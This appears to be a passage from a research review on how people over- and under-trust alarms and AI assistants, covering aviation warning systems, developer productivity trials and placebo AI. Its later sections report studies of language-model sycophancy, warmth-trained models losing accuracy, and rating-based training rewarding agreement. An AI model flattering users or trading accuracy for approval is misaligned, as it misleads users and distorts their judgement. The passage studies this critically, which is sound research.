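Real warning systems can have high rates of false or unnecessary alarms. Controllers in the United States receive a conflict alert when two aircraft may come too close, and a minimum safe altitude warning when one may be too near the ground. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of the conflict alerts and 91% of the altitude warnings for aircraft en route between airports were nuisance alerts. The estimates were based partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they might be too high, because a real alert that a controller ignored could look like a nuisance.

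*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports an extreme case from West Africa, where experts classified as false 313 of the 315 conflict alerts that one air traffic system produced over 11 months. Controllers there had only two real alerts to show them that the system could be right.

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) found no evidence of a "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond to real alarms more slowly, or ignore them, because so many have been false. The study used radar records of 497 conflict alerts, about 47% of which were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore real alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft did not come too close to each other more often.

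One possible reason, based on the records, is that controllers could see the same aircraft on their screens and often noticed the problem and acted before the alert sounded. The students in the laboratory, by contrast, had to leave a demanding task to check a gauge they could barely read. A controller who is already watching both aircraft can dismiss a false alert with little effort and does not need the alert to recognise a real conflict.

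Wickens and colleagues compared facilities that may also have differed in traffic or staffing, which could have hidden a modest effect. Slightly more than half of the alerts were real, so the result may not apply where nearly all alerts are false. The result also does not show that controllers liked or trusted the alerts.

### Pilots and collision-avoidance instructions

Pilots have a stronger system of their own, the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, requires pilots to follow this instruction even if it conflicts with one from a controller.

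Pilots often fail to correctly follow instructions from TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined radar recordings from the core of European airspace for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of controllers' associations (IFATCA), gives the main figures from a year of recordings. Pilots followed 38% of the instructions correctly, and in 34% of cases the aircraft moved in the opposite direction.

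*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* did not examine why pilots failed to comply, so these figures do not show that pilots distrust an effective system. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged that it was no threat. Others may have been following a controller's instruction, or misunderstood which way to go. Distrust is an especially poor explanation for the wrong-way movements, because a pilot who simply disbelieved the instruction would have had no reason to manoeuvre.

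Airbus offers two functions that address different possible causes of the problem. One reduces the number of avoidance instructions in congested airspace, which might help crews that distrust frequent instructions. The other helps crews to fly the manoeuvre, which would benefit those that trust the instructions but carry them out badly.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system goes further than TCAS because it flies the escape manoeuvre itself. According to Hickey in *Applications of the technology acceptance model*, ground collisions were the leading cause of F-16 aircraft and pilot losses. The US Air Force introduced the system for routine operations in 2014.

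Pilots had reason to dislike the Air Force's automatic collision avoidance system, because an unnecessary pull-up takes control of the aircraft from them in the middle of a mission, which is more disruptive than an unnecessary warning. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that test pilots' trust depended partly on how well the designers had avoided nuisance activations. It also depended on an escape manoeuvre that resembled what pilots would have chosen, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

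Automatic action also makes false alarms easier to avoid. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to understand it and respond, when it may still be unclear how the flight will turn out. A system that flies the manoeuvre itself can wait until most pilots who had noticed the ground would already have pulled up. It has better evidence by then, so it can avoid many false alarms without missing more hazards, whereas raising the threshold alone would miss more.

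The F-16 system therefore contradicts any general rule that people distrust highly protective automation. Its successes are also easier to see than those of a silent warning system. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes the first time the Air Force credited the system with keeping an F-16 from hitting the ground, in Syria. Pilots could hear of such a rescue even if the system had never activated on their own aircraft.

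The evidence does not show how much each of these features contributed. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. Pilots can report what they think changed their minds, but there was no comparison group flying with a version that activated needlessly. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) studied the system's development and also examined how culture and organisation influenced pilots' trust. Hobbs and Li describe a pilot who expected a single mistake to make others switch the system off, which suggests that even well-earned trust could be fragile.

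### Language models and errors that go unnoticed

A pilot notices nearly every false alarm from a warning system but almost none of the times it was correctly silent, so the system seems worse than it is. By contrast, a language model often seems better than it is to someone asking it for information, because many of its wrong answers look correct.

Suppose assistant G gives 10 wrong answers in every 100, most of them clumsy, and a user notices 8. Assistant H gives 20 wrong answers in every 100, but they are fluent and plausible, and the user notices only 4. G appears to be right 92% of the time and H 96%, so the user will trust H more, although it makes twice as many errors. The user will act on 16 wrong answers from H and 2 from G. Even a user who adjusted their trust perfectly to every error they saw would make this mistake.

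Unlike with alarms, people are therefore likely to overtrust a language model more often than they undertrust it, at least when they cannot check its answers and do not learn later that an answer was wrong. Removing only the obvious errors would raise their trust by more than it raised the model's accuracy.

Studies so far support parts of this argument but don't measure how often ordinary users miss errors. Liao, Lombrozo and Russakovsky describe how a model's wrong answers can sound fluent and convincing. They watched people think aloud while using a model to answer factual questions, and identified three features that affected whether people relied on an answer: the supporting explanation, any inconsistencies in it, and the sources. They then tested these features in an experiment with 308 people. Someone who doesn't know the right answer can notice an error through an inconsistency in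 the explanation, but doesn't have that clue when the explanation is consistent.

People also don't seem to have a general prejudice against machines that would offset the effect. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked participants to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

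Users can still trust a model too little. In the experiments by Müller-Trede and colleagues, a blatant mistake made people less willing to use a language model. A lawyer who sees a model make a silly error about a well-known case may stop using it for tasks it does well, such as finding inconsistent dates in a contract. If the model never makes silly errors, the lawyer may instead stop checking its answers to difficult questions. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) treats over-reliance and under-reliance as separate problems. Its 400 participants answered each question themselves before seeing a model's advice, so the study could measure both.

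Users also notice some errors quickly, such as a program that fails to run or a booking for the wrong day. For tasks like these, experience should bring trust closer to the model's real reliability, unless the remaining errors are hidden, such as slightly wrong totals from a program that runs.

The arithmetic of false alarms also applies to an AI assistant that issues warnings. Suppose an assistant reviews 10,000 sections of computer code, of which 100 contain a serious flaw. If it finds 95 of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound sections, it will produce 590 warnings, of which 16% are real. Programmers who can dismiss a false warning at a glance may tolerate this, as the controllers did. If each warning takes an hour to investigate, they may stop reading the warnings. An assistant that first tried to make the code fail, and reported only the flaws it could demonstrate, would spare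 them much of that work. It would also miss real flaws that are hard to demonstrate, and the programmers would not know it had missed them.

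## Help that takes effort, and help that only feels effective

Even a user who notices every error an assistant makes does not know how the task would have gone without it, because people usually do a task only once. They judge the help by how hard they had to think, how fast the work seemed to go and how pleasant the assistant was to use. Help that makes people think harder may therefore seem worse than it is, while help that removes effort may seem to save time when it doesn't.

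### Preference and performance in interface design

Long before people used AI assistants, human factors researchers used the term *preference-performance dissociation* for this problem, in which people prefer one design but perform better with another.

Human Factors International, a usability consultancy, gives an example from mobile phones with number keys. People normally typed a letter on these phones by pressing its key up to four times. With T9, they pressed each key once and the phone guessed the word. T9 allowed speeds of 33 words per minute, compared with 21 for the normal method. Yet more than half of the participants missed the cues that would have led them to judge the two methods correctly. One possible reason is that T9 often displayed the wrong word until the last key press, which could make it look unreliable.

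Teaching is a second case. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes research in which students preferred easy, passive lessons and thought they learned more from them, but learned more from demanding, active ones. A student who follows a clear lecture easily may take that ease as a sign of learning. Having to solve a problem shows students what they don't yet understand, which is useful but discouraging.

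The timing of ratings also matters. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective Ratings* reports an experiment in which people's confidence in their accuracy, rated during the task, predicted their performance better than ratings they gave afterwards. Sauro and Lewis found a similar pattern in usability tests.

Participants in the balancing experiment may have misjudged how much an assistant helped, even though they could judge this more easily than most users. They had balanced alone before trying an assistant, and they could see when they crashed.

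### Making people think before they see the advice

People tend to avoid mental effort. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found this tendency across a large range of tasks and participants, according to Communications of the ACM. Designers who want users to check an assistant's advice are therefore asking for effort that users would rather avoid.

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick decision and prompts the person to think. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea with 199 people and a simulated AI. Each question showed a picture of a meal, and participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

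Some participants saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click to see the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. Each person tried two of the study's designs.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
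| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions, out of 5 | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not make people more accurate overall. Based on the averages and the AI's 25% error rate, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient an estimated 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% with immediate advice, so people using the forcing designs apparently rejected some good advice along with the bad.

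If the AI is wrong on a share *e* of questions, and people respond to right and wrong advice as they did here, the forcing designs change accuracy by about

0.19e − 0.05(1 − e).

This is a gain of one percentage point when the AI is wrong 25% of the time, and no gain when it is wrong about 21% of the time. When the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, forcing people to think leads to a loss of nearly four points. These figures are rough, and people might respond differently to a better AI. But the figures suggest that forcing people to think becomes harder to justify as assistants improve, unless the remaining errors are unusually serious.

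The paper's evidence that people dislike designs that protect them is also weaker than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The average ratings are consistent with this, but the differences in trust and preference between the forcing designs and immediate advice were not statistically significant. People found the forcing designs more complex, rating their complexity 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64, but they did not find the task more difficult.

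Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more did worse on the questions it got wrong. This is a sign of misuse, not evidence that an assistant loses trust by becoming more helpful.

A later paper, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested a milder form of forcing. People saw only part of the explanation for a suggestion while they looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. In experiments with 264 and 210 people, partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions.

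### A fast assistant and a slower, more accurate one

Delayed advice can also give people time to form their own view. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) compared two assistants in a virtual-reality drone task. Seventeen people watched a dimly lit landscape from the drone's viewpoint and decided whether each object below was a target. A marker over the object turned red or blue to show the AI's advice. One assistant responded instantly and was designed to be 78% accurate, while the other took about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was designed to be 90% accurate.

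| | Fast assistant | Slow assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy of simulated eight-person teams when the AI was wrong | 74.1% | 100% |

On these figures, people would be right about 79% of the time overall with the fast assistant and 87% with the slow one. They would do barely better than the fast assistant alone and slightly worse than the slow assistant alone.

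Despite their paper's title, Baker and colleagues asked participants to rate only their confidence in each decision after making it, not their trust in either assistant. The experiment therefore can't show whether people prefer a fast, less accurate assistant to a slow, more accurate one.

Baker and colleagues also simulated the teams, by combining the recorded answers of the same 17 people afterwards and weighting them by response time. The paper reports more than 11.7 million simulated decisions, but each assistant appeared in only 150 trials, so the slow one would have been wrong in about 15. A simple majority of eight independent people who are each right 61% of the time would be right about 73% of the time, so most of the improvement to 100% would have to come from the weighting. Real teams might not achieve that improvement.

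Baker and colleagues argue that the fast assistant caused "blind compliance", while the delay gave people time to see the object for themselves. That is plausible, but participants had only 2.5 seconds to answer, so some may have responded before the slow assistant gave its answer. Speed and accuracy also changed together, so it is impossible to tell which one mattered. Parts of the method also describe an experiment that varied the participants' workload instead of the assistant, so the results need confirming in a clearer study.

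### Programmers' preferences and the time they saved

Programming allows a more direct comparison because researchers can time how long people take to write code that passes a test. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, while the others had a language model that either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

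The table combines the two kinds of help for models that offered both. People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. The models are all old, but the comparison between ratings and results is still useful.

| Model | Change in average time per task | Typing suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 4.19 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 3.3 |
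| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 5.09 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | 60 seconds faster | – | 6.9 |

CodeLlama-34b appeared to save people about a minute per task, yet they rated it lower than the smaller CodeLlama-7b, which saved them no time. This result is one of the closest matches to the claim that people undervalue the assistants that help them most.

The evidence for the reversal is uneven. The 64-second saving over working without AI could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). In the chat version, however, people with the larger model were about 23% faster than people with the smaller one (confidence interval 3% to 39%). The difference in accepted suggestions between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). GPT-3.5 also does not fit the pattern, because it saved the most time and people rated it above both CodeLlama models.

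Participants' comments suggest why they disliked the larger model. Among those who received suggestions as they typed, 54% of responses about the larger model mentioned a lack of context, compared with 32% for the smaller model. Some suggestions had nothing to do with the existing code or were in the wrong programming language. In chat, the larger model took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the smaller one. Participants could easily notice irrelevant suggestions and slow replies, but each person used only one model, so they couldn't see how long their tasks would have taken with another.

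Another measure of reliance matched the time saved more closely. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the program up to a minute later. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b remained more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. People sometimes accept a suggestion just to read it more carefully and then delete it, so keeping a suggestion is better evidence that it was useful than accepting it.

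People also rated chat as significantly more helpful than typing suggestions, although they performed about equally well with both. Similarly, people in the flight simulator preferred advice that appeared only when needed, even though it did not improve their results.

### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

The clearest evidence that help can feel more effective than it is comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random whether to allow AI for each task.

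The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, but a developer who believed the 20% figure would think the same task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI.

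The developers misjudged how AI would change the time their tasks took, though they could generally tell which tasks would be long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about .6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI.

These developers also did similar work without AI during the study, but comparing the two would not have helped them much in noticing the slowdown. Each completed an average of only seven or eight tasks with AI and about as many without it, and tasks ranged from minutes to hours. If the standard deviation of task times was about equal to their average, chance alone would typically shift a developer's comparison by about 50%, easily enough to hide a 19% slowdown.

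However, chance would make some developers too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so it does not explain why they were so optimistic on average. They might have been optimistic because the work took less effort. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it giving instructions, waiting and checking the results. One developer said the work "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference.

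Another explanation is that the participants expected AI to help and interpreted their experience accordingly. Forecasts by outside experts support this. Economists predicted that AI would reduce the time the tasks took by 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%, although neither group had done the tasks and so could not have been misled by how easy the work felt.

METR (2025) later called people's poor estimates of AI's effect a more robust lesson than the slowdown itself. Caution about the slowdown was sensible, because the developers used Cursor, an AI code editor, mostly with models from early 2025 that are now far out of date. One participant also writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they kept important or daunting tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them without AI. If others did the same, the trial would have missed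 some of the tasks where AI helped most.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first trial were 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new participants were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). The slowdown had apparently disappeared, but neither group's gain was statistically significant.

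METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, estimates an overall saving of 6%, with savings from 5% to 25% for different tasks and developers. The second trial therefore does not show how much developers now overestimate AI's help. A fair comparison also becomes harder to run as developers value AI more, because they are less willing to work without it.

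Surveys avoid this difficulty but depend on people's own estimates. In a separate METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who builds a dashboard in one hour instead of ten works ten times as fast, but gains little if nobody needed the dashboard.

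METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group it examined, perhaps because they knew how far the developers in the first trial had overestimated AI. METR also examined seven of the people who reported very large gains. It could see public results for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value AI added.

### When the help does not exist

A placebo experiment can show the effect of expectation without any real assistance. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, asked 64 people to say which of two letters had flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. The researchers told them that, in half of the trials, an AI was adjusting the pace of the task to their performance and stress. There was no AI, and the pace was random throughout. The researchers told half the participants that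 the system had improved other people's performance, and told the other half that it had made performance worse.

People did slightly better when they thought the AI was on. They responded in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and got 90.1% of answers right instead of 89.4%. Practice reduced response times more, by 23 milliseconds between the first and second halves.

Belief in the AI changed people's estimates of their performance much more than it changed their performance. Their estimates from before and after the task averaged about 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. The actual difference was equivalent to one or two answers in 200.

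An earlier study, *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), also found that belief in a non-existent AI raised people's ratings of their own performance, but it found no significant effect on how many errors they made in word puzzles. The two studies give stronger evidence for an effect on ratings than for an effect on actual performance.

In Kloft and colleagues' main experiment, telling people that the system was harmful did not remove their optimism. In an online follow-up, however, people who had to show that they understood the negative description no longer expected to answer more questions correctly with the AI. They still expected it to make them faster and to improve their performance overall. Some participants in the main experiment may not have taken in the warning.

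In *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, an article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, Welsch suggests that expectations may have skewed many studies in favour of AI. The problem is most serious when researchers compare an AI assistant with no assistant, because only one group expects help from an AI. It matters less when they compare two assistants that look alike and have the same description. In the balancing experiment, optimism about AI would probably have raised the ratings of both types of assistant, so it does not explain why the reinforcement-learning assistants received lower ratings.

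### When a lower rating is reasonable

One objection to calling these ratings mistaken is that users have good reason to take effort into account. Suppose an assistant raises a person's accuracy from 90% to 95% by making them think for two more minutes about each decision. Over 100 decisions, the person spends an extra 200 minutes and avoids five errors, or 40 minutes per error. That would be worthwhile for prescribing drugs but not for choosing restaurants, so a diner who gave the assistant a low rating would have judged its value correctly.

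The objection holds when the person rating the assistant makes the effort, receives the benefit and has a fair idea of how large that benefit is. It also depends on what the person is asked. They can reasonably consider effort when saying whether they would use the assistant again, but it should not affect their answer about whether the assistant improved their work or whether its advice is reliable.

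If Buçinca and colleagues' participants did prefer the simpler designs, they had good reason to, because the forcing designs did not improve their overall accuracy. The objection is less convincing for CodeLlama-34b. People may have found it annoying to use, but they were rating its helpfulness, and the figure for time saved already accounted for its slow replies.

After the first METR trial ended, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests that they valued something about it. Giving up some speed for easier work can be a sensible choice, and one developer in the second trial compared programming without AI to "trying to get across the city walking". But the developers in the first trial thought AI was making them faster, so they had not knowingly made that choice. Wanting to keep an assistant also doesn't show what makes it valuable. The typical respondent to METR's survey would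 have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence because answers varied widely and it had to estimate people's salaries.

Users can also give high ratings to help that creates work for someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers produced more with AI, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than individual output. The teams were not necessarily worse off, because a large percentage increase in a rare problem may still do little harm. But a developer's satisfaction doesn't reflect all the extra work and problems that AI creates for the team.

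In aviation, safety checks often benefit people other than the crew who do them. If a one-minute check catches a dangerous mistake once in 500 flights, crews spend more than eight hours on checks for each mistake they catch, and most of the people protected are passengers. Pilots may be right that the check is tedious, but their dislike of it is not a good reason to remove it.

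## Answers that agree, flatter or sound certain

People can also trust an assistant more than its performance deserves. Users miss many of a language model's errors, and an answer can impress them for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as its agreement with them, warmth, length or confidence. The evidence is strongest for agreement, although obvious agreement can have the opposite effect. Training models on users' ratings may make all of these features more common.

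### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier for it. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

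The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or, like the forum, disapproved. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot. The table shows how approval changed their answers on seven-point scales (0 to 7 for trust).

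| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

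Approval raised trust consistently but modestly. In the live chats, it raised trust in the chatbot's competence by about 0.3 standard deviations, judging by the confidence intervals. At that size, someone with the approving chatbot would report more trust than someone with the disapproving one about 58% of the time. In the meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, better performance raised trust in robots by 0.71 standard deviations. Approval affected people's belief that they were in the right about twice as much as it affected their trust.

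Trust ratings also did not show how much a reply influenced participants. In the second experiment, participants trusted the same text less when the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI, but the text changed their view of the dispute just as much.

In the live chats reported in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the reverse. Neither chatbot judged the conflict on its merits, so the chats do not show that people prefer flattery to honest advice. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and they had good reason to distrust a chatbot that condemned them. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

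The imagined disputes are a better test because the disapproving reply matched the forum's verdict. But a forum's verdict on a family quarrel is only a substitute for the truth, and the researchers deliberately chose four cases where the forum and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, disagreed.

### When people see through the agreement

Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, found that sycophancy lowered trust. One hundred people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each question, they gave an initial answer, could consult a chatbot, and then gave a final answer. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but not for the other two. Half had the standard version of ChatGPT, and half had a version instructed to agree with whatever they said.

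With the standard version, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 with the agreeable version. Stated trust rose with the standard version and fell with the agreeable one, but the fall was statistically significant only among people who saw the correct answers after each question (p = 0.0016). Among those who did not, the fall could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.26), so Carro's conclusion that the effect did not depend on checking the answers is too strong for stated trust.

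People could still become suspicious without seeing the correct answers. Someone who thinks each of their guesses has a 30% chance of being right should expect an honest assistant to agree with all three less than 3% of the time. Of the people who never saw the correct answers, 16 followed the agreeable chatbot every time, but 15 of them called its responses unreliable or inaccurate. Following it only meant keeping their own answers, so it was hardly a sign of trust.

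Carro acknowledges that the chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated. Carro also excluded 70 people, some because they had not followed the instructions and others because the chatbot had given them accurate answers instead of agreeing. These exclusions would have made the chatbot in the remaining data more consistently sycophantic than an ordinary one.

The difference in subject matter probably explains part of the conflict between these results and those of Cheng and colleagues. People who guess the month of Napoleon's death know they are guessing and want to be corrected, whereas people describing a quarrel usually have an opinion about who was right, a personal stake in it and no definitive answer to check it against.

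Tone may also affect trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun (2025) tested 224 people with a model that either kept its position or moved towards the user's, in either a neutral or a complimentary tone. Moving towards the user's position raised trust when the tone was neutral and lowered it when the tone was complimentary. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, approval similarly raised trust in the adviser's integrity by about 0.6 points when the tone was neutral, but a warm, informal tone removed nearly all of that gain. Both results suggest that agreement raises trust most when it looks like an independent judgement.

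### Training models to be warm

Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o make 3,667 model replies from real conversations warmer in style without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

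The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase reached 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. It was only 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

To check whether any further training would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so warmth is the most likely cause. The warm models kept nearly all their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smallest models, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. All five models are now old, and newer training methods may reduce the trade-off.

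Ibrahim and colleagues measured accuracy but did not ask anyone how much they trusted the models. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone alone had no significant effect on trust or ratings of quality. The evidence that warmth can reduce accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases trust.

### Long explanations and confident phrases

Steyvers and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, describe experiments in which people overestimated how often a model's answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. Changing the wording to match the model's internal confidence reduced the overestimate and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

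An answer's opening words can also affect whether people use it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |
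| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be.

Suppose two assistants each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first words every answer as certain. The second words 60 answers as certain, 57 of them right, and introduces the other 40, 13 of them right, with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". At the rates in the table, people would use 96 of the first assistant's answers, including 29 wrong ones, and 59 of the second's, including 4 wrong ones. The second assistant's hedging would lead people to use 12 fewer right answers and 25 fewer wrong ones, but anyone who measured success by how often people used the answers would choose the first.

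Hedging does not always reduce trust. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites two experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty could raise trust, satisfaction and accuracy. People have good reason to value an assistant that uses both "certain" and "maybe" if they learn that the first usually means right and the second often means wrong. The benefit depends on the hedges being informative, since attaching "maybe" to every answer would not help users tell which ones to doubt.

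It is also hard to make people doubt wrong answers in particular. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some displays of a model's uncertainty lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, by 0.23 standard deviations for a display covering the whole output and 0.40 for one covering relations within it. With or without a display, people were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, and the displays did not significantly change that difference. The displays seem to have made people more cautious in general.

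### Plans that looked good

The experiment by He and colleagues examined trust in well-organised answers that were also instructions. An AI agent wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result, and later whether they trusted the result. The table gives results for the 63 participants who could not change anything the agent did. The researchers rated the quality of the plans from 1 to 5.

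| Task | Quality of the plan | Trusted the plan | Agent's result was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| 3 | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| 4 | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| 5 | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| 6 | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of people trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the good ones. Across all 248 participants, the rank correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was only .056. People generally trusted plans less when they saw more risk, and the flawed plans were all for the riskier tasks, so people should have been more suspicious of them.

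The plan for the first task had a small flaw. It put two transactions into a single step, and the agent carried out only one of them. About half of these participants trusted the wrong result, even after watching the agent work.

He and colleagues counted trusting any plan rated below 5 as a mistake, which makes people's judgement look worse than it was on the second task. That plan was flawed but usually worked, and the share of people who trusted it was about the same as the share of times it worked. On the sixth task, the measure makes people's judgement look better than it was. The plan was good, so trusting it counted as correct, but the agent then usually chose an itinerary that did not match the instructions.

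He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the plans because the plans looked plausible, with a clear structure that covered most of what the task required. They cite an earlier fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), in which people who had help were still fairly confident in the judgements they got wrong, averaging more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. But every plan in their own experiment was well organised, so to find out how much the structure contributed, they would have needed to present the same flawed plans in an untidy form.

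Letting people step in did not solve the problem. People who could edit the plans occasionally repaired the first one but also damaged some of the good ones. When people could correct the agent as it worked, the success rate on the sixth task rose from 6% to 23%. But they were less confident in the agent's execution than people who only watched, so on that task a confidence rating would have favoured the version that failed more often.

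### When ratings become a training target

A developer can use people's ratings of answers to create a reward for reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a scoring system predicts how people would rate it, and training makes answers with high scores more likely. Any feature of an answer that raises ratings will then become more common, whether or not it improves the answer.

Suppose that users' ratings follow the formula

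rating = quality + 0.5 × agreement,

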